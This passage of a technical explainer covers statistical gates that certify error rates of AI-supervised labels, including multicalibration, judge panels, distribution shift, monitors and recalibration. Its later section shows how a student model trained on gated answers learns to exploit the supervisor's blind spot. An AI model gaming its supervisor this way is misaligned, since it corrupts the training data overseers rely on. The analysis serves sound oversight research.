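The trusted sample can suggest groups to check. In the example, about 39 of 500 randomly drawn items would have wrong labels, 30 of them from the bad group, and an expert who read them might notice what they have in common. The developer should then draw fresh trusted labels from that group, because a group picked for its many errors in one sample will tend to look worse in that sample than it is. A group that makes up 0.5% of the pool would contribute only two or three items to the sample, too few to stand out even if the supervisor got them all wrong.

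Setting a much stricter overall target, the crude method that Barber and colleagues analysed, protects even groups that nobody has named. Keeping the error rate to 10% in every group that makes up a tenth of the accepted labels requires an overall target of 1%. The number of labels lost is tolerable if the supervisor is visibly less confident on the bad group. If it is equally confident everywhere, its error rate is 7.8% at every threshold, and a gate with a 1% target accepts almost nothing.

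### Multicalibration

A supervisor may be overconfident about one group and too cautious about another. Multicalibration corrects the uncertainty scores so that they match the actual error rates within many groups at once, including overlapping groups. Candès and colleagues use it to prepare scores for PAC labeling. The procedure needs scores between 0 and 1, a list of groups and some expert labels.

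1. Divide the scores into bins, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
2. For each group and each bin, compare the share of wrong labels with the average score.
3. If the gap is larger than a chosen tolerance, shift the scores of those items by the size of the gap.
4. Repeat until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

The repetition is necessary because the groups overlap. An item can belong to both "medicine" and "questions in Spanish", so correcting the scores for one group can introduce errors in the other.

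Suppose the supervisor in the example gives every label a score of 0.05. The procedure raises the scores in the bad group to about 0.60 and lowers the others to about 0.02. A gate with a 5% target can then accept the 900 items in every 1,000 that are outside the bad group, and 2% of those are wrong. With the original scores, it would have accepted either almost nothing or a random selection.

Even with better scores, the gate doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the bad group. The good items account for only 18 of the errors that a 5% target allows, so the gate could still accept about 49 items from the bad group, 60% of them wrong. To protect that group, the developer also needs a separate gate for it.

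The developer has to use different expert labels for correcting the scores and for setting the threshold, because the threshold's guarantee requires scores that were fixed beforehand. The groups used for multicalibration can come from recorded features or from an algorithm that clusters similar items. With clustering, the developer doesn't have to describe a group in words, but it helps only if the supervisor's mistakes fall together in one of the clusters. If the expert labels contain the supervisor's mistakes, multicalibration will adjust the scores to match those mistakes.

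### Checkers of a different kind

The best protection against shared mistakes is a checker that gets its answers differently from the supervisor. A laboratory measurement or a later outcome doesn't depend on what people or models believe. A person with knowledge that the models lack can serve the same purpose. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment on people assisted by models and concluded that such knowledge probably contributed to its success. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve.

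Even models with shared biases can be useful to a developer who has trusted labels. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, points out that a judge that is right on 30% of yes/no questions is as informative as one that is right on 70%, because the developer can reverse its verdicts. Li combined 174 judges on RewardBench 2, a set of preference judgments, using half of the 1,865 items to learn how much weight to give each judge. Keeping all the judges gave better probability estimates than keeping only the five most accurate, with an average logarithmic loss of 0.006 instead of 0.013.

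A loss of 0.006 means the combined panel chose the wrong answer on less than 1% of the items. The benchmark therefore had few shared mistakes to test the method on. Li's theory also assumes that the judges err independently, given the right answer.

Learning how judges err together takes many labels. Seven judges who answer yes or no can produce 128 patterns of answers, and the developer needs trusted labels for each pattern to know how often it is right. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared a table of these patterns with simpler methods that combine the judges' separate verdicts. The simpler methods had a lower error in 16 of 20 tests on real data, though the difference was clear in only 11. In artificial data where the right answer depended on a combination of six judges, the table's squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were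 enough labels to cover the patterns.

Panels calibrated this way are best used to produce uncertainty scores. The gate that uses those scores is then certified on the trusted labels, so the judges' shared mistakes can only reduce the number of labels it accepts.

### Bounding the shared errors

A developer who has to calibrate on a checker's answers can still allow for the worst possible overlap. Since c is never larger than η, the formula for the measured error implies

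e ≤ measured error + η

This bound holds however the mistakes overlap, and for any number of possible answers. In the example, the bound is 4.8% + 3% = 7.8%, which is exactly the true error rate because the supervisor shares all of the checker's mistakes. To promise a 5% error rate with this checker, the developer would have to aim for a measured error of 2%. If the supervisor is known to share at most 80% of the checker's mistakes, the amount added to the measured error for yes/no questions falls from η (3 percentage points) to 0.6η (1.8 percentage points).

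The bound requires a reliable upper limit on η, and establishing that limit also takes trusted labels. To show with 95% confidence that a checker is wrong on at most 3% of the items, the developer needs trusted labels for at least 99 randomly drawn items, even if the checker makes no mistakes on them. Those labels could instead calibrate a gate directly, so measuring the checker is worthwhile mainly if the developer can reuse the result for other supervisors or pools.

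For a guarantee on the accepted labels, η must also be the checker's error rate on those labels. If a checker is wrong on 3% of the pool and the gate accepts 30% of it, all of the checker's mistakes could be among the accepted items, making its error rate there 10%. This is a realistic danger because a supervisor may be very confident about a misconception that its checker shares.

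## Calibrating on checkable tasks and labelling harder ones

Even a checker that never makes mistakes can check only some tasks. A developer may have trusted labels for exam questions and short programs, while the pool also contains open research problems and programs too long for anyone to verify. A threshold set on tasks with known answers works for the others only if an uncertainty score means the same thing on both kinds of task, and recent experiments show that it often doesn't.

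Suppose a gate accepts easy and hard items equally often, and 2% of the accepted labels are wrong on easy items and 25% on hard ones. If 90% of the items are easy, the accepted-label error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 25% = 4.3%

A large enough random sample of these items would certify the gate at 5%. Now suppose the developer applies the same threshold to a pool in which only 30% of the items are easy. The error rate becomes

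0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 25% = 18.1%

The supervisor is as accurate as before on each kind of item, and the certificate was correct for the first mix but doesn't apply to the second. The margin was also thin, since the error rate passes 5% once hard items make up more than 13% of the pool. Drawing the calibration items at random from the pool would prevent the problem, but only if experts can label every item drawn.

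### How far the error rate can move

Statisticians measure how much two populations differ by their total variation distance d, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If d is 0.1, replacing 10% of the first population's items could turn it into the second.

With the threshold fixed, "the prediction set contains the true label" is an event, so its probability differs by at most d between the calibration population and the pool. If d is 0.1, coverage of 95% can fall to no less than 85%. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023) prove a more general bound of this kind, which also lets the developer give more weight to the calibration items that most resemble the new one.

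A gate is more fragile because its error rate is calculated over only the labels it accepts. Suppose it accepts 400 of 1,000 items and 20 of those labels are wrong, an error rate of 5%. With d = 0.1, the pool can differ in 100 of the 1,000 items. In the worst case, 100 accepted items with correct labels are replaced by 100 accepted items with wrong labels, so 120 of the 400 accepted labels are wrong, an error rate of 30%.

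In general, let a be the acceptance rate in the calibration population and α the error rate there. A share αa of the items is both accepted and wrong, and this share can rise by at most d in the pool. The share that is both accepted and right, (1 − α)a, can fall by at most d. If both happen, the acceptance rate is still a, and the error rate is

(αa + d)/a = α + d/a

The guarantee weakens most for gates that accept few labels, since a smaller acceptance rate a makes d/a larger. Lowering the target α barely helps, because d/a doesn't depend on α. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% among accepted labels at an acceptance rate of 40%, d could be at most 0.02, even if the gate made no mistakes on the calibration tasks.

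Most shifts do less damage than this. In the example with easy and hard items, d is 0.6, but the error rate rises by only 0.6 × (25% − 2%) = 13.8 percentage points. Calculating this smaller figure requires knowing the error rate on hard items. The distance d also depends on how often the labels are right, so nobody can measure all of it from unlabelled items. Comparing two sets of questions can show that they differ, but not that the supervisor is equally reliable on both.

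### Giving hard items more weight

If the calibration set contains some hard items, the developer can count them more heavily. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Each calibration item's weight is the frequency of such items in the pool divided by their frequency in the calibration population. In the example, the weight is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 for easy items and 0.7/0.1 = 7 for hard ones. The table applies these weights to 1,000 accepted calibration labels.

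| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted labels | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels | 18 | 25 | 43 |
| Weight of each label | 1/3 | 7 | |
| Weighted number of labels | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Weighted number of wrong labels | 6 | 175 | 181 |

The weighted error rate is 18.1%, which matches the true rate in the pool, so the developer would know to tighten the threshold. For prediction sets, the threshold becomes the score below which a share 1 − α of the total weight lies. The total includes the new item's weight, which is assigned to an infinite score and replaces the "+1" in the unweighted formula.

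Unequal weights make a sample less informative. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000²/5,000 = 200, so the 1,000 labels are about as informative as 200 drawn from the pool.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) sets out two requirements for this approach. Every kind of item in the pool must also occur in the calibration population, because calculating its weight would otherwise involve dividing by zero. The chance that a label is right for a given item must also be the same in both, so that only the mix of items differs.

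Tasks that nobody can check fail the first requirement, because the calibration set can't contain any of them. A developer might get around this by describing items more coarsely, such as by subject and length, so that checkable and uncheckable items share the same descriptions. But the second requirement then becomes the strong claim that a question experts can settle and one they can't are equally likely to get a wrong label whenever they have the same subject and length. Testing that claim would require trusted labels for the uncheckable questions.

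Even when both requirements hold, the developer usually has to estimate the weights. Liu and colleagues studied gates that must keep the error rate below one limit and the acceptance rate above another, and that certify nothing if they can't guarantee both. They prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, then however large the sample, there is a case where a suitable threshold exists but a valid method certifies nothing at least half of the time. Their practical method therefore assumes that the weight is constant within predefined groups of items.

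Liu and colleagues tested the method in 1,024 simulated settings. It issued certificates in 583 of them when the weights were known, but in only 8 when the weights were estimated. None of these certificates was false. Three methods without the full guarantee each failed clearly in some settings, and one of them, a form of weighted conformal prediction, did so in 40. Liu and colleagues also tried to carry a threshold from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to NewsQA, which asks about news articles. Their method did not certify the threshold, and a later diagnosis suggested that no threshold could have met both limits.

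The method needs more trusted labels as the developer sets the acceptance limit closer to the highest acceptance rate possible at the error target. Halving the gap requires about four times as many.

### Learning from mistakes after they happen

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, makes no comparison between calibration items and pool. It moves the threshold in response to mistakes. Kotte applied it to gates with the following rule, here for an uncertainty score:

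new threshold = old threshold + γ × (α − mistake)

"Mistake" is 1 if the gate has just accepted a wrong label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, each accepted mistake lowers the threshold by 0.009, and every other item raises it by 0.001. The threshold settles when one item in ten is an accepted mistake. (Kotte prints the same signs for a score that is higher when the label is more reliable, which would loosen the gate after a mistake. The results suggest that the code had it right.)

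Adding up the changes over T items gives

average mistake = α − (last threshold − first threshold)/(γT)

If the threshold stays strictly between 0 and 1, the average is within one percentage point of α after 10,000 items, regardless of the items' order or distribution.

This average counts every rejected item as free of mistakes, so it behaves like a dataset error rate. At a 10% target and an acceptance rate of 25%, 40% of the accepted labels could be wrong. A gate that rejects everything also loosens with each item until it starts accepting wrong labels again. The rule works only if someone finds out whether each accepted label was wrong, which eventually happens for weather forecasts but never for tasks that nobody can check.

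Kotte tested the rule on language models doing tasks such as answering factual questions and extracting names from text, with a target miss rate of 10%. When the data changed gradually, a fixed threshold failed to meet the target in 15 of 25 cases, and the adaptive rule failed in one. When Kotte made difficult items up to three times as common, the fixed threshold's miss rate rose from 8% to 56%, while the adaptive rule's stayed below 12%.

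Moving to a different dataset was much harder. In 16 tests, Kotte calibrated the gate on one dataset and applied it to another, for instance from one set of trivia questions to another or from names in news reports to names in social media posts. The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of them, as did the adaptive rule at each of seven step sizes. The few runs that met the target rejected almost everything. But the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new items, so even a gate calibrated on the new dataset would have had to reject at least a third of the labels. The tests therefore don't separate the effect of changing datasets from that of a very demanding target.

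### Monitors

On the same 16 transfers, Kotte also ran a monitor that receives the correct answer to every item, including the ones it rejects. It never exceeded the target. On other data, where the target was easier to reach, it accepted between 65% and 97% of the items.

For each threshold, the monitor runs a continuous test that tracks a quantity like a gambler's capital. The capital starts at 1, grows when a label below the threshold is right, and shrinks when one is wrong. If the true error rate is α or more, the capital can't grow on average, and it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The gate uses a threshold only once its capital is large enough. In a related test that Kotte uses for calibration, with α = δ = 10% and the largest permitted bet, a right label multiplies the capital by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. Reaching 1/δ = 10 then takes 48 right labels if none are wrong, and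 each wrong label adds about 12 more.

Kotte proves that a gate can't offer this protection against arbitrary shifts if it receives the answers only for accepted items. This follows from the two-worlds argument, because the gate has no information about the new tasks until it accepts a label, so it would have to accept the first one with no evidence about it.

Complete feedback is an odd requirement for building a training set, since a developer who has the right answer to every item doesn't need the supervisor's labels. The monitor is more useful for a live service that has to make decisions before the answers arrive. For a training set, checking a random sample of the pool takes less work.

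*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that work without knowing the correct answers, using language models that choose from a list of options, such as the possible topics of a customer's message. One monitor measured how far each question lay from familiar ones in the model's internal representation. This distance was almost useless for finding mistakes. A wrongly answered question was farther away than a correctly answered one 54% of the time for one model and 50% of the time, the same as guessing, for the other.

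Another monitor compared how often the model chose each label with how often it had done so before. It caught 95% to 99% of the changes in the mix of classes that other detectors missed, but those changes hadn't made the model less accurate. When Saeed and colleagues removed the right option from the list, every answer was wrong, but the gate still accepted about 60% of them. The distance monitor couldn't detect this failure because the text of the questions hadn't changed.

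### Tests on harder and unfamiliar tasks

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest test of a change in difficulty between calibration and testing. Three small language models answered multiple-choice science questions from the ARC Challenge benchmark. Salem and colleagues sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard, calibrated on equal numbers of each, and tested on a mix with 50% hard and 17% easy questions. They repeated the test 500 times, with a target error rate of 10% and δ = 5%.

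They first defined difficulty by the answering model's own uncertainty score. This made the test partly circular, because a shift towards hard questions was then a shift towards high scores, so they repeated it using a different model's score. For this second version, the table shows the share of trials in which the error rate exceeded 10%, next to the result without any shift.

| Model | One threshold, no shift | One threshold, harder mix | Separate thresholds, harder mix |
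|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 39% | 7% |

The shift made missing the target about three to four times as common, and using a separate threshold for each difficulty level removed most of these misses. Many of the misses were probably small. In the circular version, Qwen3-4B missed the target in 47% of trials, although its average error rate was 9.9%.

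The first column already exceeds the permitted 5%. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set, but their method also considers 100 thresholds and picks the loosest one that passes the test, a flaw it shares with HyPAC. They also count a miss whenever the observed error rate on a finite test set exceeds 10%, even if the true rate doesn't.

Salem and colleagues' full method combines thresholds for nested groups and falls back on a broader group when a narrow one has too little data. It met the target more reliably, but on the unshifted data it cut Qwen3-4B's acceptance rate from 85% to 48%. When they tightened a single threshold until it accepted as many answers as the full method, the single threshold protected the difficulty groups about equally well in five of six comparisons. Most of the protection therefore came from rejecting more answers. But without trusted labels for the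 hard group, a developer wouldn't know how much to tighten the single threshold.

Completely separating easy and hard items better matches the situation of someone who can check only easy tasks. When the threshold was set on easy questions alone, 23.3% of the answers accepted from Qwen3-4B on hard questions were wrong. Another test went in the other direction, with difficulty defined by the model's own score. A threshold set on hard questions accepted no answers to easy questions, although a threshold set on easy questions accepted all of them with an error rate of 0.8%. Calibrating on hard tasks therefore leads to rejecting good labels on easy ones, while calibrating on easy tasks lets through bad labels on hard ones.

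Some shifts in the data do little harm. Huang and colleagues calibrated Conformal Labeling on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied it to artificially brightened ones. The classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 53% at the strongest of five settings. The error rate among accepted labels was between 5.6% and 5.9% at a 5% target, and between 11.7% and 11.8% at a 10% target. They call the method robust to moderate shift, although the error rate exceeded its target in every test on brightened photographs.

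The result could have been considerably worse. Their correction for the supervisor's accuracy assumes the same share of wrong labels in the pool as in the calibration set. If the wrong labels had kept the same distribution of scores, the error rate at the strongest setting would have been up to

10% × 47.3%/26.7% = 17.7%

It was presumably lower because the classifier became less confident in its mistakes on the brightened photographs, so the gate rejected more of them. If a supervisor stayed confident on unfamiliar tasks, the gate would not reject more of its mistakes in this way.

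Saeed and colleagues found such misplaced confidence when they applied thresholds certified mostly on familiar tasks to nine unfamiliar settings, with three training runs each. On bank customers' messages, which had 77 possible topics, and on financial tweets, even the most confident 5% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

The choice of score made a large difference. When the score was the model's highest probability, the error rate exceeded a 10% target in 15 of the 27 tests with Qwen3-0.6B and in five with Qwen3-4B. A learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the two likeliest answers reduced these counts to five with the smaller model and three with the larger. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a probability of, say, 60% means something different with four options than with 77. When the gate accepted only single-label prediction sets,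 the error rate exceeded 10% in 14 tests with the smaller model and nine with the larger.

A developer can test how well the gate handles harder tasks by calibrating it on the easier half of the checkable tasks and testing it on the harder half. If it fails there, it can hardly be trusted on uncheckable tasks. If it passes, the score still predicted label accuracy after one increase in difficulty, which is some evidence, but no guarantee, that it will do so after the next.

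### How training moves the distribution

A threshold depends on the supervisor's scores as well as on the tasks, so a change in the model can invalidate it even if the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues found that changing the prompt was enough. When they told Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the acceptance rate fell from 67% to 36%.

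Further training can have a similar effect. Saeed and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated fine-tuning made the coverage of prediction sets collapse before accuracy fell, so a developer who watches only accuracy would miss the loss of coverage.

The same problem arises when a student becomes the next supervisor, as in the chess experiment with Trust Functions, because the old threshold was set using a different model's scores. The right answers haven't changed, so the developer can often reuse the trusted labels and just compute the new supervisor's scores on the same items. But the calibration items and the pool can differ in two new ways.

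A new supervisor that relabels items it trained on may repeat their wrong labels with high confidence. The calibration items don't reveal this overconfidence, because the supervisor never trained on them. The remaining pool may also consist of items that the previous gate rejected, which are harder than average. In that case, the calibration set has to exclude items that the previous gate would have accepted, or the new gate will look better than it is.

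Reusing the same trusted labels also lets them influence the student, since they helped decide what it trained on. Fresh labels avoid this.

Training does the most damage when the student writes the answers that the supervisor judges, as in reward modelling. Suppose 60% of the student's answers are good, and the gate accepts 80% of those. Another 2.5% of the answers are bad, but the supervisor confidently rates them as good, and the gate accepts them all. It rejects every other answer. For every 1,000 answers, the gate accepts 480 good ones and 25 bad ones, so 5.0% of the accepted answers are bad.

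Suppose the student learns to produce good and bad answers in the same proportions that the gate accepted. The next batch is about 95% good and 5% bad. The gate again accepts 80% of the good answers and all of the bad ones, so the error rate rises to 6.1%. Each further round multiplies the ratio of bad to good answers by 1/0.8 = 1.25. With the threshold unchanged, the error rate reaches 11.3% in the fifth round and 28.0% in the tenth.

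Real training doesn't reproduce the accepted answers this exactly, but a shift in the same direction is a general concern. The gate lets through every answer that exploits the supervisor's blind spot and only some of the good ones, so training on accepted answers makes the model exploit the blind spot more often.

### The cost of recalibrating

The usual remedy is to finish training, freeze the model and then calibrate on the tasks it will face. Chen and Li (2026) did this in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* with a model that solves mathematics problems within a fixed limit on output length. They trained Qwen3-8B on one set of problems, then used a few hundred labelled problems from the harder Omni-MATH set to choose a new threshold. The model gave wrong answers to 30.3% of the Omni-MATH problems without a gate and 5.8% with the new threshold, within the target of 6.5%.

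Those percentages are shares of all the problems. The gate accepted right answers to only 16.6% of the problems and wrong answers to 5.8%, so about a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong (5.8/22.4). As training labels, these answers would be far less accurate than a reader might expect from the 6.5% target.

Salem and colleagues measured how many labels a new task requires. They moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to ARC and recalibrated the gate using only labelled ARC questions. With 25 labels, the gate accepted nothing, because certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 accepted answers with no errors. It accepted 28% of the answers with 50 labels, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500. With the old MMLU-Pro threshold, it accepted 29%.

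Whenever training changes the model or its pool, the threshold has to be certified again with more trusted labels. Saeed and colleagues set aside 160 trusted labels for this at each training stage. After the last stage, the recertified threshold for the original tasks gave an error rate of 4.7% for Qwen3-4B and 11.6% for Qwen3-0.6B, against a target of 10%. The 11.6% rate comes from about 260 accepted answers, so the excess could be due to chance.

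Stricter guarantees require more labels. At a 5% target and 95% confidence, each round needs at least 59 accepted calibration items. If the gate accepts 40% of the items, that means about 148 trusted labels per round, or 1,480 for ten rounds. To limit the chance of any miss across all ten rounds to 5%, the developer has to divide δ among the rounds, as among groups. This raises the minimum to 104 accepted items, or 260 trusted labels, per round. Ten rounds would then take 2,600 labels, more than a year's work for an expert who needs an hour for each.

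Experts may need more time in later rounds, because a more capable student's answers are harder to check. Once experts can no longer check a random sample of those answers, the developer can only use the threshold from an earlier round.
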